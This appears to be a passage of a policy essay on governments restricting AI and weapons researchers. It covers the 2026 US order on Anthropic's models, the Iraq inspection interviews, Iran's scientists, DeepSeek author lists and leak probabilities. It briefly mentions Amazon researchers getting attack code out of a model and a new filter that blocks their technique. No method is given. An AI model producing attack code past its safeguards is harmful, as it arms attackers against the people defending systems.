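Anthropic objected that the order was disproportionate to the danger. In its tests, much weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that the Amazon researchers had obtained. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 100 security experts also asked for the order to be lifted. Their letter, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), argued that it was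 dangerous to take good defensive tools away from Americans when Chinese models were only months behind.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. One of the regulations it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called that breadth unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, saw a deeper mismatch, because export controls are meant to regulate things that cross a border, and these models stay on servers in the United States while people elsewhere use them.

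Most of these arguments would have applied even if Anthropic had employed no foreigners. Just Security's article on vetting deals with the employees directly, proposing that companies decide each person's access based on what they could do with it and on their foreign ties and conduct. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face a thorough one.

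In the wartime cases, a rule based on nationality would have kept out Fuchs, but it would also have kept out Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and let in Hall, who was born in New York. Individual vetting has limits too, as Fuchs had passed British security checks. It also would not remove the legal obstacles for Chinese researchers, who have no equivalent of the licence exceptions that cover some controlled technology for citizens of partner countries.

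The department eased the licence requirement in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, it let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the requirement. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use it, even though they could use the more dangerous Mythos 5 without one.

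On 30 June the department dropped the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as an uneasy truce. The department could still send a letter imposing a similar requirement on another model or company.

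### Keeping foreigners out and keeping citizens in

The order to Anthropic cut foreigners off from the technology but left them free to travel. China's approval rule lets researchers keep working but controls their travel. A Chinese engineer who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have flown to Beijing the next morning with everything she had learned, though export law and her contract would still have limited what she could say. Chen Yu, the invented researcher in Hangzhou, knows this week's results but cannot fly abroad.

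A foreign intelligence agency would find it easier to meet the engineer from Anthropic, but her knowledge would become more outdated every month. She might also be more willing to talk. Someone who has lost her work because of her nationality has a reason to go home and perhaps a grievance, as Qian did.

The clearance directive is the American control closest in form to the Chinese approval lists, because both require researchers to ask permission before each trip. But the directive's terms are public, and people accept them in return for access to government secrets. Officials can refuse a trip because of the risk it poses, whereas Chinese agencies reportedly list people because they are important. Cleared Americans must report a marriage, but their spouses do not need permission to travel abroad.

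The June order had less to do with travel but resembled the Chinese measures in how the state acted. Officials gave a private AI company an unpublished instruction that took effect at once and restricted some employees because of who they were rather than anything they had done. However, Anthropic could complain in public, a customer could sue, and the order lasted 18 days.

Qian's detention is the nearest American equivalent to the exit bans on the Manus founders. In both cases the authorities barred specific people from leaving the country, although Qian was a foreigner in the United States.

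American citizens have sometimes faced travel restrictions too. In 1952 the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport, so he missed a scientific meeting in London. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. That decision rested on what he was doing overseas, so it would be a weak precedent for stopping an AI researcher who merely knew something valuable.

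## Inspectors and state-controlled scientists in Iraq and Iran

International inspectors had a legal right to question scientists in Iraq, a right Western agencies did not have with the scientists who built the Soviet and Chinese bombs. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the rest until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, took over when inspections resumed in November 2002.

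Iraq is the best test so far of people-based verification in a country where the state controls the people. Saddam Hussein's government controlled its scientists unusually tightly and had to accept inspectors with unusually wide powers. Much of what Iraq first told the inspectors was false, and the American and British governments did not believe its account even after it had become largely true.

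### Why scientists wanted minders

A minder is a government official who sits in on an interview. In Iraq, minders came from the National Monitoring Directorate, the office that dealt with the inspectors. A scientist who expects a minder to report every answer has a strong reason to repeat the government's account, even if the minder never interrupts.

Many scientists asked for a minder themselves. In December 2002 Sabah Abdel Nour, a professor who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme, told journalists that inspectors had offered him a private interview, but he had apologised and asked for an official from the directorate to be present, according to Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002). The next month, IAEA inspectors and directorate officials flew on the same helicopter to a site in northern Iraq, where the inspectors had planned another private interview. The interviewee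 declined to talk alone, so an official sat in, according to an IAEA press statement (2003).

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge of UNMOVIC, understood these requests. If a scientist met inspectors alone and the inspectors searched a secret warehouse the next day, the security service might blame the scientist. A minder could confirm that the scientist had revealed nothing. Chen Yu, the invented researcher in Hangzhou, would have the same reason to want a witness, even if her company had broken no rule. Blix also assumed that any room in Iraq without a minder would have a hidden tape recorder, so he never expected much from interviews there.

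The inspectors' own mistakes made interviews less useful. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer. Some recordings were unusable, and inspectors who compared notes afterwards found that they had understood the same answers very differently. They also had to word questions carefully, because a slip that embarrassed the regime could put the scientist in danger.

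Interviews still helped inspectors find gaps in Iraq's account of VX, a nerve agent. But the inspectors also needed purchase records, information from foreign suppliers, chemical samples and defectors to prove that Iraq had made more progress with VX than it admitted.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, was the most senior Iraqi to speak to inspectors without a minder. He fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. Two weeks later he talked for about three hours in Amman with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other officials. One of them took the notes now public as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

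Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. Iraq had kept what it would need to start again, including blueprints, moulds for missile parts and two missile launchers. Officials had asked weapons staff to take documents home.

By then the defection had already had its greatest effect. The Iraqi government did not know how much Kamel would reveal, so it hurried to give its own account first. Within two weeks it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it led inspectors to a huge collection of weapons documents at a chicken farm. It blamed Kamel for hiding the documents, an accusation he dismissed as a joke.

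Iraq's declarations became much more detailed after Kamel defected in August 1995, and UNMOVIC concluded in 2007 that much of their content was accurate. The defection was only part of the reason, because UNSCOM had uncovered the biological programme earlier that year, partly by tracing imports. But a government that keeps its experts at home avoids the pressure Iraq faced once someone who knew its secrets was beyond its reach.

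Kamel was not always right. One of the officials asked him about a crash programme, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel. Kamel said there had been no such programme, although Iraq had already admitted to it. Iraq also released documents showing that the programme had existed, according to Asia Times (2003).

Kamel was right that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his account had little influence on the decision to go to war. In 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited his defection as evidence of how much inspectors could miss. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, Newsweek reported that Kamel had described the destruction of the weapons. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!, but the UNSCOM notes show that Newsweek was correct. Newsweek also reported that the inspectors had kept Kamel's statement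 quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more.

Kamel's death was a warning to anyone tempted to follow him. In early 1996 he and his brother returned to Iraq after pleas from their family and assurances from the government. Saddam's security services killed them both, according to Asia Times.

### What Resolution 1441 allowed

In November 2002 the Security Council gave the inspectors new powers to interview people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Key factor* attributes these powers to the limited results of interviews in the 1990s. Some proposals for an AI treaty would copy these powers.

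The new powers are in Resolution 1441, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) prints in full. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give the inspectors immediate and private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose to hold the interview in Iraq or abroad, and could help the person and their family leave the country. They alone would decide whether an Iraqi official could attend. Paragraph 7 entitled them to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes.

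These terms bound the Iraqi government but did not oblige any scientist to talk. Officials could tell a scientist to decline a private interview instead of forbidding it themselves. The resolution instructed Blix to report Iraqi interference to the Council, but it would be hard to prove that the government was behind a scientist's refusal.

The inspectors also had difficulty getting scientists' names. Iraq supplied over 500 in late December, according to a statement on the IAEA's website. UNMOVIC judged the list inadequate because it left out people whom Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. The Iraq Inquiry records that Britain gave the inspectors a database of about 6,000 names, with little information about who had worked on weapons after 1991. The nuclear inspectors had less need of a list. According to Dawn, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told reporters that they already knew almost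 all the scientists involved.

### How many private interviews took place

UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Nearly all 14 took place in the last few weeks before the war. Earlier counts appear in UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) and a speech by Blix on the website Al-Bab.

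| Date in 2003 | Private interviews requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 13 | None held |
| 28 February | 28 | Everyone refused at first; three later changed their minds |
| 7 March | 38 | Ten people had accepted |
| 18 March, when the inspectors left | 54 | 14 held |

The timing suggests that the government was deciding who would accept. It had reportedly discouraged scientists from agreeing to private interviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. On 20 January the government promised to "encourage" them instead. Three people who had refused changed their minds just before the next round of talks, in early February. Seven of the ten who had accepted by 7 March did so in the preceding week, when an American invasion looked close. It is unlikely that seven scientists all lost their fear of Saddam in the same week. If the government told them to accept,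 it could also have told them what to say.

Some scientists agreed to be interviewed without a minder but wanted a tape recording, which would prove to the security service, as a minder would, that they had revealed nothing. In March UNMOVIC called off an interview with a chemical researcher who insisted on recording it. According to a statement published by the IAEA, this was the fifth private interview since 28 February to fail because of a condition the interviewee set. Nine had gone ahead in the same period.

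The IAEA was more flexible about taping. According to the Iraq Inquiry, only two of the 17 people the agency interviewed agreed to talk alone and without a recording. The agency still reported that most of the interviews had significantly helped it understand the state of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. The number of strictly private interviews is therefore a poor measure of what inspectors learned. An engineer can explain what a machine is for even with an official in the room, and inspectors who have seen the machine can check the explanation.

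Neither agency reported holding any interview outside Iraq. The IAEA had settled the arrangements for such interviews just before inspections stopped. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that he intended to request them soon, but the UN withdrew the inspectors 11 days later.

### The dispute over taking scientists abroad

The American government had been pressing for interviews abroad for months. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that in December 2002 the government asked UNMOVIC to aggressively encourage Iraqi scientists to defect, and that some American officials wanted to remove unwilling experts by force. They argued that scientists would tell the truth only if Saddam could not punish them or their families. VOA News quoted an American official who promised support for people who wanted to talk and expressed concern for relatives who might remain in Iraq.

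Blix publicly replied that UNMOVIC would not abduct anybody or act as a "defection agency". At first he had the impression that the Americans wanted him to kidnap people, an idea he found atrocious. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC had decided it could not take anyone who declined to go. Iraq's position made volunteers unlikely. By 10 January it had effectively ruled out letting its scientists leave for interviews, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), which relays a Washington Post report.

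Blix also doubted that interviews abroad would produce much. The Americans suggested that a scientist could bring up to ten relatives, but Blix pointed out that the regime could still punish someone left behind. China's reported approval rule for researchers' spouses and children has a similar effect, although it threatens nobody with violence. A researcher who travels alone has to think of the people at home before saying anything the government would dislike. Under American pressure, Blix eventually concluded that he had to ask Iraq to let people leave.

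The Americans were right that fear kept scientists quiet, but taking them abroad would probably not have settled whether Iraq still had the weapons. Suppose a chemist had flown to Cyprus with ten relatives and told UNMOVIC that Iraq had destroyed everything in 1991. Kamel had told UNSCOM much the same in Jordan eight years earlier. An official who was sure the weapons existed could have dismissed the chemist's answer as an attempt to protect a relative still in Baghdad.

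Sources who are safely abroad can also lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials used his story to argue for war. UNMOVIC searched for such laboratories and found none, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made them up. He had no minder, but he had a reason to tell his hosts things they would find valuable. An AI treaty that offered whistleblowers asylum or money would have to deal with the same incentive.

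### What the scientists were hiding

According to the Iraq Inquiry, John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair in January 2003 that the interviews could "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story" and that Iraq was worried about this. Scarlett assumed that Iraq had a cover story, and anyone who shared that assumption would naturally take a scientist's refusal to talk as a sign of hidden weapons.

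After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq and questioned its scientists, some of them in detention. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. The country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the group found no sign that Iraq had made more. The nuclear programme had also ended in 1991.

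At first, all 28 people whom UNMOVIC asked for a private interview refused, although Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Scientists guarding real stockpiles could not have refused more often, so the refusals were not evidence of stockpiles, however suspicious they looked. The large number of refusals did not strengthen the case, because they probably all resulted from the same government instruction and the same fear.

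In 1991 a group of Iraqi scientists poured away anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces. They were afraid of what he would do if he found out, so they left the site out of the account they gave the inspectors, hiding proof that Iraq had got rid of a weapon. UNMOVIC confirms that Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004, after Saddam's fall, that they had destroyed biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. According to the Arms Control Association, UNMOVIC had obtained the names of people involved in destroying the anthrax, but the UN withdrew the inspectors before they could interview them.

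Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, buried documents and some centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his Baghdad garden. He kept them there for 12 years, through both rounds of inspections, and handed them to the Americans in June 2003. An inspector who sensed that Obeidi was hiding something would have been right, but the parts were left over from a programme that had ended in 1991, and Iraq would have needed years to build a working plant from them.

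Even an honest witness could have misled the inspectors. In late 2002 Saddam told his senior commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which surprised some of them. Before then, a general with no minder and no fear of punishment might have sincerely told UNMOVIC that the weapons existed.

The Iraqi government also had reasons other than hiding weapons to obstruct inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group found that the government equated their presence with continued economic sanctions, which were ruining the country. The government also suspected UNSCOM of collecting intelligence that other states might use to attack Iraq.

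Still, suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at the start of 2003. Iraq concealed weapons programmes until 1995, and in autumn 2002 Blix thought it probably still had something. He began to doubt this when his inspectors searched sites suggested by British and American intelligence and found no weapons of mass destruction. In February 2003 he asked Blair whether it would not be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little.

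Physical evidence did more than interviews to support Iraq's account. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs designed to carry biological agents and buried the remains. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC together accounted for 128 of them by digging, according to the Arms Control Association. The fragments could not show how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed, according to Blix's final report, which is summarised in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). An AI company that had abandoned a forbidden line of research would have no such remains to show inspectors. It would have to rely on computer records, which it could alter, and on its researchers' word.

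### Fakhrizadeh and the killing of Iranian scientists

The IAEA wanted to question Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's secret work on nuclear weapons until 2003, but Iran refused. The Security Council mentioned the refusal when it put him on a public sanctions list in March 2007. In 2015 the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work without interviewing him. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named him on television and told viewers to remember the name. Assassins shot him dead on a road east of Tehran in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel.

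Between 2010 and 2012, attackers had killed four other Iranian scientists and engineers, most of whom had links to the nuclear programme. During its war with Iran in June 2025, Israel openly killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. One of them was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had been on the same UN sanctions list as Fakhrizadeh and had survived a bomb attack in 2010.

A government that expects attempts to assassinate its scientists has good reason to hide them. It may remove their names from papers, restrict their travel and refuse to tell foreigners where they live or work. A government hiding a violation would do the same things, so inspectors who are refused can't easily tell whether the state is protecting its scientists, concealing a violation, or both.

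An interview could itself endanger a scientist, because inspectors would learn what the person looks like, how much they know and where they will be on a particular morning. After the early killings, Iranian officials accused the IAEA, without public proof, of helping the killers identify their targets. But inspection agencies do not always look independent. UNMOVIC acknowledges that UNSCOM relied on staff lent by governments and that many people believed it was under American influence. A complete list of weapons scientists, like the one Resolution 1441 required Iraq to supply, would be very useful to an assassin if it leaked.

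After the attacks of June 2025, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA and made the safety of scientists one of the conditions for resuming it. In January 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had since visited the 13 declared facilities that were not hit, but not the three main bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The agency could not check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. People who had worked at the three sites might know, but Iran now had even more reason to keep them away from foreigners.

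Iran was already refusing access to Fakhrizadeh by March 2007, almost three years before the bombing that began the 2010–2012 killings, so a wish to protect him from assassins is a weak explanation for the original refusal, though a much better one for later refusals. The killings made Iran's excuse more believable. Fakhrizadeh's own killing also destroyed evidence, since nobody can now ask him what he did after 2003.

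Inspectors could also offer safer interview conditions to test whether a state's motive was to protect its scientists. They might let the government choose the place at short notice, take no photographs and identify the scientist only by a number. A state that wanted only to protect its people should be willing to accept some version of this, though it might still refuse if it did not trust the inspectors to keep a secret. A state with something to hide might also accept, and send someone with a rehearsed story.

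No government is known to have killed an AI researcher to slow down a rival. But Chinese officials had a protective reason for their 2025 travel advice, as they feared that a foreign government would detain an executive. If China refused to let treaty inspectors meet Chen Yu, it could say it was protecting her, and that might be true even if her company was also breaking the treaty.

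## What outsiders still learn when researchers cannot travel

In all the older cases, outsiders learned something about the scientists' work even though the state hid important parts of it. The same has been true of Chinese AI companies so far.

| Case | Controls | What they hid | What stayed visible | How information got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb programme, from 1946 | Closed cities, censored letters, exit visas | The plutonium reactor at Ozersk before the 1949 test; later, the switch to centrifuges | Shipments of materials from Germany; large sites, once planes could photograph them | Shipping papers, fallout, photographs |
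| German specialists in the Soviet Union | Isolation from weapons work, a waiting period before going home | What Soviet designers planned next | Who the specialists were and roughly where they worked | Intercepted letters, interviews after their return |
| Chinese bomb programme, 1958–64 | False names, secret postings | The use of uranium in the first bomb | The test tower at Lop Nor, the outside of the Lanzhou plant | Photographs, then fallout |
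| Manhattan Project | Aliases, censored letters, travel limits | The design of the bomb, from Germany and the public | A gap in American physics journals | Reports that Fuchs and Hall gave to Soviet couriers |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Minders, pressure to refuse private interviews | The biological weapons programme until 1995; later, proof that the weapons were gone | Imports, buildings, bomb fragments | Kamel's defection, documents, searches |
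| Iran, from about 2007 | Refusal to let inspectors question Fakhrizadeh | What he did after 2003 | His name and former role | Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 |
| Chinese AI companies, from 2025 | Travel advice, passport custody, prior approval, exit bans | Failed experiments, plans, unreleased models | Papers, authors' names, released models | Published work, anonymous sources who spoke to reporters |

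Outsiders usually learned who the leading scientists were and where they worked. They had far more trouble learning the scientists' plans, which might exist only on paper in a few safes.

Few of the leaks depended on a scientist making an approved trip abroad. Fuchs handed over his report 35 miles from Los Alamos, Kamel fled, and the German specialists talked after the Soviet Union no longer needed them. Heinz Barwich, who defected during a conference in Geneva, is the main exception. A state that only stops its AI researchers from travelling may therefore be blocking a route that sources have seldom used. However, an agency may meet a source at a conference years before the source tells it anything.

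The comparison makes secrecy look weaker than it was, because it can include only secrets that eventually came out. Even some of those came out too late to be of much use, such as the first Soviet bomb, which the United States detected from its fallout.

The nearest thing AI research has to nuclear fallout is a released model, which anyone can test. But a state that wanted to hide what its researchers had achieved would not release the model, so outsiders would have to rely mostly on papers and people.

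### What DeepSeek's author lists reveal

In February 2025, at about the time DeepSeek's parent company began holding employees' passports, two researchers at Stanford University were collecting data on DeepSeek's staff from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications run by a non-profit organisation. Their study for the Hoover Institution, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), started with the 223 people named on the five papers that DeepSeek had released since January 2024. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and listed at least one university or employer for 201. Zegart and Johnston then used a script to reconstruct where each person had worked and when.

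Of those 201 people, 111 had only ever been affiliated with institutions in China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. In total, 171 of the 201 were most recently affiliated with a Chinese institution.

The papers also show who matters most. Zegart and Johnston named 31 authors who had worked on all five. DeepSeek's credits for its V3 model separate researchers and engineers from the staff who label data or handle business and compliance, and the R1 paper identifies 18 core contributors among nearly 200 authors. A foreign agency interested in DeepSeek's training methods could, in an afternoon, draw up a list of people to approach, and holding the researchers' passports did nothing to prevent that.

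The 49 authors with American experience had links to 65 institutions in 26 states, so a fair number of people in the United States must know one of them. A former supervisor has an innocent reason to write to an old student and may get a reply, but mostly knows what the student could do some years ago. Most of these authors also did not stay long enough to make many close friends.

Some of OpenAlex's matches look wrong. The American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's list include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas, which seem unlikely employers for people who train language models. They also list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved between China and the United States several times, although he took his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in Hangzhou. Chinese names lose their characters and tones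 in Latin letters, so many people's names look identical in an English-language catalogue, and OpenAlex probably merged people who share a name. If so, the study overstates how many of DeepSeek's authors have worked abroad. An intelligence agency that relied on such a list might approach the wrong person, and a treaty inspector might ask to interview the wrong person.

The Hoover Institution update of June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 authors, but gives affiliations for only 271 of them. The share of authors whose affiliations outsiders could identify therefore fell from 90 to 76 per cent in about a year. This could happen without DeepSeek hiding anything, because a company that hires many recent graduates has more researchers whose backgrounds are hard to trace, even if it names them all. In the 2025 study, the authors without a known affiliation had published an average of about four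 papers each, which suggests that they were early in their careers.

The update also found 31 people on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so these are apparently the same 31 people as in 2025. The whole core group was still credited when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, some months after the reported approval rule came into use. So far China has restricted these people's travel without hiding their names.

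If DeepSeek credited its next model only to "DeepSeek-AI", outsiders could still use the 356 names for a while to know whom to ask about, but they could not tell who had joined since April 2026 or who had moved into a more important job. If the company stopped publishing altogether, outsiders would also lose the role labels and the descriptions of what those people had built.

DeepSeek could also assign some staff to secret work and keep naming everyone else on its papers. The author lists would look as complete as before, because readers wouldn't notice the absence of someone who had never appeared on a paper. Even a researcher who had already published could move to secret work unnoticed if the company kept adding their name to papers about other projects. The lists are good evidence of who worked on a published model, but they don't rule out other work at the company.

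### What a conference sample would miss

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the think tank's China centre published in September 2026, covers far more people in less detail. The NeurIPS conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the study traced about 40 per cent of those authors from their first degree to their current employer. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own histories. AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

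Of the researchers in the sample, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the United States had 46 per cent and China 27 per cent. Among those with a first degree from China, 69 per cent now worked there, up from 57 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Travel controls can hardly have caused much of it, because the papers were submitted in the spring of 2025, well before the reported approval rule.

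Carnegie's sample is large but includes only a minority of the field. It contains 10,280 people, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which also cites a count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China by the data company Digital Science. About 4,200 people in the sample work in China, or 8 per cent of those 51,000. If Carnegie had traced every NeurIPS author, and the others resembled the sample, the number working in China would have been about 10,500, or a fifth. Many of the remaining 40,000 probably do work of little interest to a foreign government. But an engineer who keeps enormous training runs from crashing may never write a conference paper, and would be among the most useful people to talk to.

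Peking University and Tsinghua University employ the most researchers in the sample, followed by KAIST in South Korea. In 2022 Google came first. Google has had no obvious shortage of AI researchers since then, so its fall may mean that its researchers submit fewer papers. If the same is true of companies elsewhere, a conference sample will show more about universities than about the private firms to which China extended its travel rule in 2026.

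Withheld papers could also reverse Carnegie's main finding. If 1,000 of the 4,200 people in China joined a secret project and stopped submitting to NeurIPS, while everyone else carried on as before, only 34 per cent of the remaining sample would work in China, against 38 per cent in the United States. This calculation uses the exact shares in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. A reader would wrongly conclude that China was losing its best researchers, when 1,000 of them had moved to a secret project there.

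An analyst can avoid this mistake by following a fixed list of names instead of drawing a new sample each time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did this in an earlier study, which tracked where 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 had since gone. If some people on such a list had vanished, the analyst would know which ones were missing. Flyorov inferred a secret American project from a similar absence in 1942.

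Most of the blanks on a modern list would have more ordinary causes, such as a job in finance or at a company that has stopped publishing. Some disappearances would leave no blank. If Chen Yu, the invented researcher in Hangzhou, joined a covert AI project and didn't update her OpenReview profile, an analyst would find her old employer there and stop looking. The check works better when many people with the same unusual specialism disappear at once.

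### Visits and talks that continue

Some Chinese AI experts still travel to the United States and meet people at its leading companies. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

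Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down advanced AI if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Concordia is well placed to answer both questions, and the answers would be useful to anyone negotiating a treaty. But it is not a frontier laboratory, and its staff are unlikely to know what DeepSeek or Alibaba is training. The visit is also weak evidence about the approval rule, because the rule reportedly covers leading people at AI and chip companies, and nothing suggests that it covers anyone at Concordia.

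Chinese companies have been less willing to meet some Americans even inside China. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai for the first time in seven years. They met officials, diplomats and think-tank experts but not some of the leading technology companies they had asked to see. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said "that is itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

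The companies had ordinary reasons to refuse. The commission reports to Congress on China as a security problem, and its members arrived just as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. An executive who agreed to a meeting would have risked trouble in Beijing for little benefit in Washington. Concordia, by contrast, wanted its meetings and came to talk about a subject both governments say they want to discuss.

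Officials can still learn from talks between governments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who had argued that such talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Chu is right that a diplomat can learn something from which subjects the other side raises or avoids. But Chinese officials decide who attends and what those people may say, so the talks cannot replace a chance conversation with an engineer.

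American companies may also learn about Chinese labs from the queries sent to their own models. InternetUA relays a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude. If they did, Anthropic could look at the queries and perhaps work out what the two companies were using its model for, even if none of their researchers travelled abroad.

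Researchers who move to China also leave former colleagues behind. Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, moved to Tencent, according to KrASIA. People at OpenAI know what he worked on and what he thought was promising, so they can guess Tencent's plans better than a stranger could. Their guesses will become less accurate every month, as the German specialists' knowledge did during their cooling-off period.

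### How likely someone is to talk

Even if a state kept the researchers in a covert AI project at home and their names out of print, one of them might still tell outsiders about it. A simple calculation shows how the chance of a leak depends on the number of people who know about the project. The inputs are invented, because nobody knows how often such researchers would talk.

Take a covert project in which 200 people know enough to reveal it, and give each of them a 0.5 per cent chance of informing outsiders in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 200 keep quiet for a year is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one disclosure is the remainder:

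1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

The chance of a disclosure rises to about 95 per cent over three years. If surveillance and travel controls cut each person's yearly chance of disclosing something to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance is about 18 per cent in one year and 45 per cent in three. The state could therefore find the controls worthwhile even if some people still talked.

The record at Los Alamos gives the lower figure some support. Historians have identified at least four people there who passed information to Soviet intelligence, including Fuchs and Hall. The laboratory's staff grew to a few thousand in little more than two years, so four people is very roughly 0.1 per cent a year. But others may have escaped notice, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally, which made it easier for a physicist to justify helping.

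The assumption of independence is doubtful because people in one project work under the same security officers and hear about the same punishments. The Iraqi scientists who refused private interviews, for example, were probably all following one government instruction.

Silence is more likely than the simple formula suggests when the same conditions affect everyone. Suppose there is an even chance that security is so tight that nobody will talk, and that otherwise each person has a 1 per cent chance of talking each year. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 43 per cent instead of 63. If security stays the same, waiting three years raises that chance to only 50 per cent, instead of 95, because there is an even chance that nobody will ever talk.

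A shared event, such as a fatal accident, an unpopular order or a colleague's arrest, might instead persuade several insiders to talk in the same month. Outsiders could then compare their accounts, which matters because a single source can be mistaken or lying.

A disclosure also has to reach someone who understands and believes it. CIA analysts explained away accurate evidence from the chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, and Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons did not prevent a war. If outsiders understood and believed only one disclosure in three, the chance of at least one useful disclosure from 200 independent insiders within a year would fall from 63 to 28 per cent.

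Numbers of staff matter because AI systems are taking over more of the research. The table applies the same formula to smaller projects.

| People who could reveal the project | Yearly chance for each person | At least one disclosure in one year | At least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 53% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
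| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
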